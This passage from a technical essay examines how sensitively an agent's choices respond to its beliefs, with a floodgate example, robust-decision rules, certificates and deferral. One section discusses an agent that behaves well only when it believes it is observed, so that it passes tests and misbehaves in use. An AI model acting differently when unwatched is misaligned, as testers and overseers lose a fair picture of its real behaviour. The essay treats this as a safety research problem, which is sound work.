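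1. The average of Δ(*a*)/β under P, minus KL(P, P₀), equals the average under P of ln(P₀(*a*) exp(Δ(*a*)/β)/P(*a*)).
2. An average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average, which here is the logarithm of the sum in the constraint. That is at most 0.
3. So the tampering lowers the agent's expected reward by at most β × KL(P, P₀). It lowers it by exactly this much if Δ(*a*) = β ln(P(*a*)/P₀(*a*)).

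In the floodgate example, let *p* = 0.20 and β = 5, and let the base give each action probability 1/2. The operator then opens the gate 88% of the time. The opponent's best move is to lower the value of opening by 2.83 and raise the value of leaving it closed by 7.17, which makes both worth −12.83. An operator who always opened the gate could get as little as −13.47.

Brekelmans and colleagues find that this pattern holds in general. When the opponent makes its best move, every action that the agent uses is equally good. Husain and colleagues prove that the agent's policy is optimal for the altered rewards, but in a single decision where all the actions tie, every other policy is optimal too. These policies are smooth because the opponent always makes the agent's actions tie, and the mixture of actions needed to keep them tied changes gradually with the rewards.

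The protection is oddly limited, because the opponent can lower one reward only by raising another. For example, if opening the gate is really 1 worse than the operator thinks, and leaving it closed is exactly as good as they think, the error is outside the set for every β.

Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus leaves the policy unchanged, but the guarantee is weaker than it appears. For two actions, the bonus adds 5 ln 2, or 3.47, to the objective, so the operator's guarantee appears to rise from −12.83 to −9.37, which is higher than the actual value of either action. Brekelmans and colleagues explain that the opponent's worst tampering then only raises rewards. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, also warn that the method is not robust for the reward function it trains on.

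These results are also of limited use when the world model is wrong. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) proves that penalizing the policy is equivalent to allowing for uncertain rewards when the agent knows its transition probabilities. An error in those probabilities is equivalent to some change in reward, but that change may lie outside the set of rewards the penalty covers. Eysenbach and Levine prove a guarantee for wrong transition probabilities, but the agent has to train on a different reward, which is roughly the logarithm of the original plus a bonus for actions with unpredictable results. Calculating the bonus requires a good model of the environment, unless the unpredictability is the same everywhere.

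In practice, an entropy bonus seems to help more than this suggests. Eysenbach and Levine trained simulated robots to put a peg in a hole, then moved the hole in the most damaging direction they could find. When the shift was small, robots trained with and without the bonus succeeded almost every time. With shifts of 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only those trained with it still succeeded, and with larger shifts neither group did. The bonus had taught the robots many routes to the hole, and some still worked after it moved. In another task, they knocked an object out of place partway through, and only robots trained with a large bonus were robust to the bigger knocks.

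### What caution costs

The table compares three operators whose estimates may be off by up to 0.03. It gives the worst case over all estimates and all errors of that size.

| Rule | When the gate opens | Lowest expected value | Largest loss compared with the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | from 0.10 | −13 | 3 |
| Maximin | from 0.07 | −10 | 6 |
| Minimax regret | gradually, from 0.07 to 0.13 | −11.5 | 1.5 |

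Maximin gives the best worst-case outcome but can waste the most. If the estimate is just above 0.07 and the true chance is 0.04, the operator pays 10 to avoid an expected loss of 4. Hansen and Sargent warn that focusing only on bad outcomes can produce extreme policies that do poorly in normal times.

The next difficulty is choosing the radius. Watson and Holmes regard the nature and size of the set as the main challenge for this kind of method. With *N* past occasions, two standard errors near the tie are about 0.6/√*N*. A maximin operator who uses this as the radius opens the gate when the estimate is at least 0.04 after 100 occasions, 0.07 after 400, and 0.094 after 10,000. As the radius goes to zero, the operator becomes an ordinary maximizer.

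Under minimax regret, the ramp also gets steeper as evidence accumulates, but the estimate's standard error shrinks at the same rate, so a change of one standard error in the estimate always moves the probability of opening by 0.25. A policy can therefore become far more sensitive to its belief without becoming more erratic.

A badly chosen set of beliefs can make the agent ignore its evidence. One common set, which Watson and Holmes describe, contains every mixture of the agent's belief with a share ε of some other belief. The worst case puts that whole share on the worst outcome. If a closed gate might conceivably burst the dam, at a loss of 1,000,000, a share of 0.03 takes 30,000 off the value of leaving it closed. The operator would open the gate every day, even in a drought. This policy has no jumps only because it never changes. Hansen and Sargent recommend inspecting the worst-case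 belief. An operator who saw that it gave the dam a 3% chance of bursting each day would know that the set was too large.

If the truth lies outside the set, the floor no longer holds. Suppose the estimate is 0.05 and the true chance is 0.20. A maximin operator with a radius of 0.03 leaves the gate closed and gets −20. Daniel Long, Melvyn Sim and Minglong Zhou proposed robust satisficing (2023) to avoid choosing a radius. The agent sets a target instead, and takes the policy with the smallest *k* for which

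expected utility under any belief ≥ target − *k* × (distance of that belief from the estimate)

Suppose the operator's target is 2 below the best estimated value, which makes it −7 when the estimate is 0.05. Opening the gate with probability 0.4 just meets the target if the estimate is right, and falls short by at most 60 times the error in the estimate. If the true chance is 0.20, this policy is worth −16. As the estimate rises to 0.08, the probability of opening rises continuously to 1. When the estimate is correct, the operator does up to 2 a day worse than with the best choice, and someone still has to choose the target.

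All these rules take the agent's utilities as given, so caution about beliefs can make the effects of errors in those utilities worse. Suppose again that opening the gate ruins fields worth 1,000, which the operator's utility leaves out, and that estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 0.20. A maximizer and an operator who follows minimax regret each ruin the fields on 50% of days. The maximin operator is more careful about floods, so they open the gate more often and ruin the fields on 65% of days.

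## Limited sensitivity of choices to beliefs as a safety target

The operator with the gentle ramp, a softmax agent and a posterior sampler all change their action probabilities gradually as their beliefs change. A developer could require that any AI system's action probabilities change by at most *n* times as much as its beliefs, with both changes measured in total variation distance. Simchowitz and colleagues call a rule with this property *n*-Monte Carlo, after the Monte Carlo method of calculating with random draws, because any rule that uses only *n* draws from the belief has it. Posterior sampling has *n* = 1, the ramp from 0.05 to 0.15 has *n* = 10, and a maximizer at the floodgate has no finite *n*.

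### What the limit guarantees

Simchowitz and colleagues consider an agent that faces a fixed but unknown world, chooses *H* times, and learns from the results. Its prior belief is at distance ε from the correct one. In any world, the average rewards of the best and worst actions differ by at most *B*. The theorem compares the agent's expected total reward with what the same rule would have earned from the correct prior:

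1. After any given history, the two versions of the agent have action probabilities that differ by at most *n* times the distance between their current beliefs.
2. By the de-conditioning lemma, those beliefs are on average at most 2ε apart, however much the agents have seen. So the action probabilities are on average at most 2*n*ε apart.
3. Match up the two agents' histories so that they stay together as long as possible. They part at each step with probability at most 2*n*ε, and so at some point in *H* steps with probability at most 2*nH*ε.
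4. Histories that part can differ in reward by at most *B* per step, or *BH* in total. The expected difference is therefore at most 2*nH*²ε*B*.

With *n* = 1, *B* = 1 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.2 out of a possible loss of 10 when *H* = 10. Doubling the number of choices quadruples the bound. At *H* = 500 the bound is 500, the most the agent could lose, so it guarantees nothing from there on.

For safety, the third step may be more useful than the last, because it limits the change in the probability of any event, including events that the agent's utility leaves out. In the example with *H* = 10, a wrong prior can add at most 0.02 to the probability that the farmers' fields are ruined, compared with the correct prior.

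Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the growth can be quadratic in the worst case, using an example that amounts to a row of slot machines. One ordinary machine pays nearly 1 every time, and the other ordinary machines pay almost nothing. A special machine has a probability ε of paying exactly 1. Otherwise it pays a tiny amount whose size reveals which ordinary machine pays nearly 1.

A posterior sampler with the correct prior tries the special machine with probability about ε at each step, because that machine might be the best. Once it does, it earns nearly 1 at every remaining step. A second sampler, whose prior rules this out, never tries the special machine, and if there are enough ordinary machines it will probably never find the good one. The difference in expected reward is about ε × ((*H* − 1) + (*H* − 2) + …), or roughly *H*²ε/2, a quarter of the upper bound.

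### Persistent errors and ordinary ones

Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, measure the error in the prior with KL divergence and get a bound that grows more slowly than the total variation bound. For posterior sampling with two actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the error adds a loss of at most the square root of the divergence per step, regardless of the number of steps. A divergence of 0.001 therefore adds at most 0.032 per step. Over 500 steps, this loss and the ordinary loss from learning total at most about 34 out of a possible 500, whereas the total variation bound guaranteed nothing.

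The slot machine example doesn't contradict this, because Cai and colleagues assume that trying one action reveals nothing about the others, whereas playing the special machine reveals everything. The divergence in the example is also infinite, because the wrong prior gives zero probability to something that is possible under the correct one.

Even the slower bound includes a penalty that does not shrink over time, as does the bound in *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025). The penalty remains because posterior sampling may hardly ever try an action that it wrongly gives little chance of being best.

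Less contrived errors can do much less damage. *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026) reports simulations in which changing the prior's mean and spread hardly affected regret. For two actions and two possible worlds, Liu and Li prove that if an agent's prior assigns probability 1 − ε to the true world, its regret grows at most in proportion to √(ε*H*), as long as ε is small enough and no single observation is too revealing.

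### The safety argument

The case for limited sensitivity as a safety target has three premises:

1. World models contain small errors.
2. If an agent's choices have limited sensitivity, small errors leave its behaviour close to what its testers saw.
3. Behaviour close to what testers found safe is about as safe.

If all three premises are true, a system that passes its tests should be about as safe in use as it was in testing, even though its model of the world is slightly wrong, but each premise needs qualification.

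### Are the errors small?

The first premise depends on how one measures errors. If an operator uses an exact record of past river levels as a belief, that belief may be at total variation distance 1 from the truth, however long the record is. The limit then permits any change in behaviour.

The distance between beliefs can be chosen to suit the errors one expects, such as the Wasserstein distance for levels that are slightly off, but the choice affects which rules pass. A posterior sampler that is certain of a 9.9% flood rate never opens the gate, and one that is certain of 10.1% always does. In total variation, these two beliefs are at distance 1, so the change in behavior is within the limit for *n* = 1. In Wasserstein distance they are only 0.002 apart, and the behavior changes just as much however close the two rates are to 10%, so the sampler fails for every *n*. Softmax at a temperature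 of 5 passes by either measure, because its probability of opening never changes by more than 5 times the change in the flood rate.

A developer who wants protection against both kinds of error would therefore need to set two limits, and some rules that look smooth by one measure would exceed the limit on the other.

### Does behaviour stay close to what was tested?

Simchowitz and colleagues' theorem compares two agents with slightly different priors in the same world. Testing raises another problem, because a deployed system may encounter evidence that was absent from its tests, and this could move its beliefs far from any that the testers tried.

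The limit helps testers generalize from the beliefs they have tried. Suppose they can accept a difference of 0.05 in the probability of opening the gate. With *n* = 10, a test at one value of *p* covers every value within 0.005 of it, so 100 tests cover the whole range from 0 to 1. This becomes impractical with more states, because there are about 4 trillion ways to divide probability among ten states in steps of one percentage point.

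Testers can sometimes learn more from a maximizer. Each option's expected utility is linear in the belief, so an option that is best at two beliefs is also best at every mixture of them. An operator who maximizes and opens the gate at *p* = 0.11 and at *p* = 0.20 will also open it at every value in between, so two tests are enough for that whole range, even though the policy has a jump elsewhere. This works only if the testers know that the agent is a maximizer with fixed utilities. The sensitivity limit would be more useful for a system they understand less well, if they could establish that the system satisfies it.

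### Is nearby behaviour about as safe?

A small change in total variation can still make a catastrophic act far more likely. With *n* = 1, an error of 0.01 in the belief could raise the act's probability from zero to 0.01. An agent that made 100 independent choices at that probability would have a 63% chance of committing the act at least once.

The reward can account for catastrophes, but then *B* is very large. If a catastrophe reduces the reward by 1,000,000, the bound for ten choices rises from 0.2 to 200,000.

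Gradual changes in behaviour can also be dangerous when a mixture of two safe plans is unsafe. Suppose a car is ten steps from a tree in the middle of the road. At each step it moves half a metre left or right, and it must end up at least two metres from the centre line to get past. Always going left or always going right is safe, but a policy that changes gradually from one to the other must at some point give left and right equal probability. If the car then chooses a direction at random at each step, the moves tend to cancel out and it hits the tree about 66% of the time.

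The remedy is for the car to draw once and keep to the result, so that it always gets past. This satisfies the sensitivity limit because the limit compares agents with the same history, and a car that has started left continues left even if its belief is slightly different. The drawback is that the car will also ignore late evidence, such as a cyclist on the left, unless the designer lets strong evidence override the draw.

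Finally, the tested behaviour may itself be unsafe, like that of an operator who leaves the fields out of the calculation, in which case staying close to it does not protect anyone.

### What the limit costs

A policy that ignores its beliefs has *n* = 0, so it meets any limit on sensitivity. For example, an operator who never opens the gate, even when a flood is certain, meets the limit. The limit therefore makes sense only alongside a requirement to choose well, and meeting either one makes the other harder to meet. The table gives the smallest worst-case loss that a floodgate policy can achieve across all beliefs, where loss is measured against the best choice at each belief.

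| Limit *n* | Smallest guaranteed loss | Policy that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | opens 90% of the time at every belief |
| 1 | 4.7 | opens 47% of the time at *p* = 0, then rises with *p* |
| 5 | 1.25 | ramp from 0 to 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.63 | ramp from 0.05 to 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.13 | ramp from 0.09 to 0.11 |

A limit of *n* = 10 causes little loss here, but it would cause a large loss for an alarm that warns of dam bursts. Suppose a false alarm causes a loss of 1,000 and failing to warn of a burst causes a loss of 1,000,000. The alarm should then sound once the probability of a burst, *p*, exceeds about 0.001. If it is silent at *p* = 0, however, the limit allows it to sound at most 10% of the time at *p* = 0.01. Its expected loss there is at least about 8,100 (0.9 × 9,000) higher than if it always sounded.

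The limit restricts how sharply choices respond to beliefs, not to evidence, so strong evidence can still change a choice abruptly. If a sensor detects a crack and the probability of a burst rises from 0.0001 to 0.9, an alarm with *n* = 10 can go from silent to certain to sound at once. The limit is a problem for the faint warnings that matter most when the stakes are high, because a threshold at 0.001 requires an *n* in the hundreds. A single value of *n* for all of a system's decisions would probably be too loose for some and too strict for others.

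Limiting *n* may also rule out agents that are better at learning. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a problem with 20 actions, 16 possible worlds and ten choices. Four of the actions gave little reward but could quickly reveal which world the agent was in. Posterior sampling never tried them, because none of them was the best action in any world. A rule that looked one step ahead tried them first, even with a wrong prior, and with the correct prior it got much more reward than any version of posterior sampling. Yet the paper's theorem guarantees only *n* = 4,600 for this rule, and at that value the reward bound is useless for ten choices unless ε is below about 0.00001.

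### Ratio limits on named acts

A narrower target would limit sensitivity only for the acts that people fear most. The developer would list these acts and require that a change of δ in the belief multiply the probability of any listed act by at most exp(κδ), for some fixed κ. Softmax satisfies a limit of this form, as the exponential mechanism does in differential privacy.

With κ = 10, an error of 0.01 can raise the probability of a listed act by only about 11%. Since no two beliefs are more than 1 apart, even a complete change of belief can multiply that probability by at most about 22,000. A listed act with a probability of one in a billion at some belief would stay below one in 45,000 at every other. Alarms and ordinary choices about the gate could still change as sharply with beliefs as they need to.

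The developer still has to know that the act is rare at some belief, and tests can't easily establish this. If an act never occurs in 1,000 independent tests, its probability could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about 3 million tests without the act. A cap on the act's probability relative to a trusted base distribution, like the quantilizer's, holds at every belief, but someone must then justify trusting that distribution.

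The list is another weakness, because a system might do something disastrous that nobody thought to include, or reach a listed result through a series of individually harmless steps.

### A required margin, with deferral

Another target allows the jump but keeps the agent from acting alone near it. Suppose the operator must ask an engineer whenever the margin is below 0.02, that is, when *p* is between 0.08 and 0.12. If the operator's estimate is off by less than 0.02, every action they take without asking is the one they would have taken with the correct belief.

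Lamport's objection to default actions applies here, because the operator must now decide whether to ask. Two jumps, at 0.08 and 0.12, have replaced the old one at 0.10, and another rule for doubtful cases near those values would only move the jumps again.

The objection is mathematically correct, but the new jumps are between acting and asking, and choosing wrongly between these may be much less serious than choosing wrongly between opening the gate and leaving it closed. At *p* = 0.08, where the operator should clearly leave the gate closed, asking unnecessarily wastes a little of the engineer's time. Failing to ask at 0.081 also has little effect, since the estimate would have to be off by 0.019 to change the best action.

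This defence works only if the agent can safely wait for an answer. Lamport gives the example of an aircraft that can't stop and must get past a balloon. The pilot can go left, right, over or under, or take any course in between, but having more directions to choose from doesn't help in the way that being able to stop would. Suppose an aircraft starting far enough to the east passes east of the balloon, and likewise for the west, above and below. The starting positions around the edge of a large enough rectangle then lead to positions that surround the balloon. If the final position depends continuously on the starting one, some starting position inside the rectangle must lead straight into the balloon.

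How well deferral works also depends on the person who answers. Near a tie, the options have almost the same expected utility under the operator's own utility function, so the engineer helps most when they know something the operator's model lacks, such as what the fields are worth. If forecasts cluster around 0.10, the engineer will get a call nearly every day and may start to agree without looking.

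### The same behaviour when unobserved

A third target concerns one belief, the probability the agent assigns to being observed. An agent that behaves well only under observation will pass its tests and then behave differently in use. A general limit on sensitivity doesn't prevent this. Suppose an agent behaves well with a probability equal to the probability it assigns to being observed. It has *n* = 1, the same as posterior sampling, yet it always misbehaves when it is sure that nobody is watching.

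The developer could instead require *n* = 0 for this belief alone. The agent's action probabilities would then have to be the same whether or not it thinks someone is watching, with its other beliefs held fixed. The agent could still respond as sharply as necessary to evidence about floods, so this target avoids most of the drawbacks of a general limit. It also directly supports the second premise of the safety argument, since it makes behaviour under test a fair sample of behaviour in use.

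It is difficult to change an agent's belief about whether it is being watched or tested without also changing its other beliefs. A camera above the floodgate suggests that someone is watching, but also that help is nearby, and an operator might reasonably act differently if help is nearby. A sign that the situation is a test also suggests that no real fields are at risk. The target should cover only changes in behaviour caused by the belief about being watched or tested, but a tester who sees the behaviour change can't always tell which belief caused it.

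Testing also requires observing the system while it believes that nobody is watching. Its own reports may not help much, because the probabilities Claude stated in Anthropic's reruns seemed to follow from its actions. Identical behaviour can also be bad. An agent that ruins the fields whether or not it believes it is being watched meets this target, though its testers would at least find out.

### Certified policies

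Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, already prove limits on how sensitive trained policies are, usually to changes in what the agent observes. In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026), for example, an adversary alters the agent's observations within a fixed total budget while the true state of the environment stays the same. A certificate is a proof that the policy's performance will not fall below some level whatever the adversary does within that budget.

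Many of these methods rely on adding noise. At the floodgate, an operator could add a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.03 to the estimate of *p* and then act as a maximizer would. They would open the gate 37% of the time at *p* = 0.09 and 63% of the time at *p* = 0.11. The noise turns the jump into a ramp with *n* of about 13.

*CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) gives the corresponding result for a whole sequence of choices. If the agent's total reward lies within a range of width *W* and the noise in its observations has standard deviation σ, then changing the observations by a total of *d* changes its average total reward by at most about 0.8*Wd*/σ. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 100, σ is 0.1, the average is 80 and the developer needs at least 50. The average can fall by 30, so the bound guarantees acceptable performance for changes of total size up to about 0.038. This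 limit is called the certified radius, and a sharper formula based on the normal curve raises it to 0.084. The paper's method trains policies to have a larger certified radius.

Li and colleagues also describe two earlier approaches. CROP, by Wu and colleagues (2022), certifies individual actions by using the gap between the two highest smoothed action values to calculate how far an observation can change without changing the chosen action. CARRL, by Lütjens and colleagues (2020), computes the lowest value each action could have under any observation near the actual one and takes the action where this is highest, as a maximin agent would. In their own experiments, Li and colleagues found that training agents to avoid risk generally raised the certified level of performance, especially against larger changes, but that too much caution lowered it again.

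Other researchers limit the Lipschitz constant of the neural network itself. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) notes that earlier work did this mainly to stop humanoid robots from shaking. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) limits the constant for a policy that imitates an expert and uses that limit to derive a robustness certificate.

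These limits can be much stricter than the policy's behaviour requires. The usual calculation multiplies together a bound for each layer of the network. Five layers that can each double a change give a bound of 32, even if no input change is ever doubled five times. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves that deleting weights from a network never worsens a bound of this kind, but acknowledges that the bound may be loose. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* notes that a policy with a large Lipschitz constant isn't necessarily fragile. The floodgate's maximizer is an extreme case, because its constant is infinite but its losses near the jump are very small.

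A certificate may also cover a different policy from the one in use. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), a study of agents that must reach their goals without colliding, certifies policies with added noise. But the noise reduced the success rate to about 65% even when nobody tampered with the observations, so the study recommends using the policies without the noise. The certificate is then only a rough check on how smooth the trained policy is.

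### Observations and beliefs

An agent's choices can be stable under small changes in its beliefs without being stable under small changes in its observations, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the operator wrongly thinks that the river gauge never reads 2.417 metres unless a flood is coming. When the reading changes from 2.416 to 2.417, the operator's flood probability rises from about 0.01 to 1. If the operator uses posterior sampling, the probability of opening the gate rises by the same amount, so the policy still has *n* = 1. But it would fail any reasonable certificate of robustness to gauge errors.

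Conversely, suppose a certificate guarantees that an operator's choice will hardly change if the gauge is off by a centimetre. This covers errors in the reading, but not errors in the operator's beliefs about what the reading means. If the operator is wrong about the level at which the farms flood, they will make the wrong choice, and small gauge errors will hardly change it.

A developer may therefore want both kinds of guarantee, but sensitivity to beliefs is harder to certify in a trained network. A tester can change the network's observations directly, but the network may not store its beliefs in any form that the tester can find. Changing the observations and watching the actions tests the link from observation to belief together with the link from belief to action.

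For agents with an explicit belief, Simchowitz and colleagues describe a design that guarantees limited sensitivity. The part of the system that chooses actions sees only *k* worlds drawn at random from the belief. If two beliefs are δ apart, their draws can be matched so that each pair differs with probability δ. All *k* pairs are then the same with probability at least 1 − *k*δ, in which case the system does the same thing under both beliefs. The policy's *n* is therefore at most *k*, whatever the rest of the system does with the draws, even if it is a large neural network that nobody understands.

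This guarantee can be loose too. An operator who draws 900 outcomes and opens the gate if at least 10% are floods has a certified *n* of 900, but the probability of opening never changes more than about 40 times as fast as *p*. The guarantee also holds only if the network gets no other information about the belief. If it receives the raw evidence as well as the draws, it can form its own belief, and the proof no longer limits how sharply it responds.
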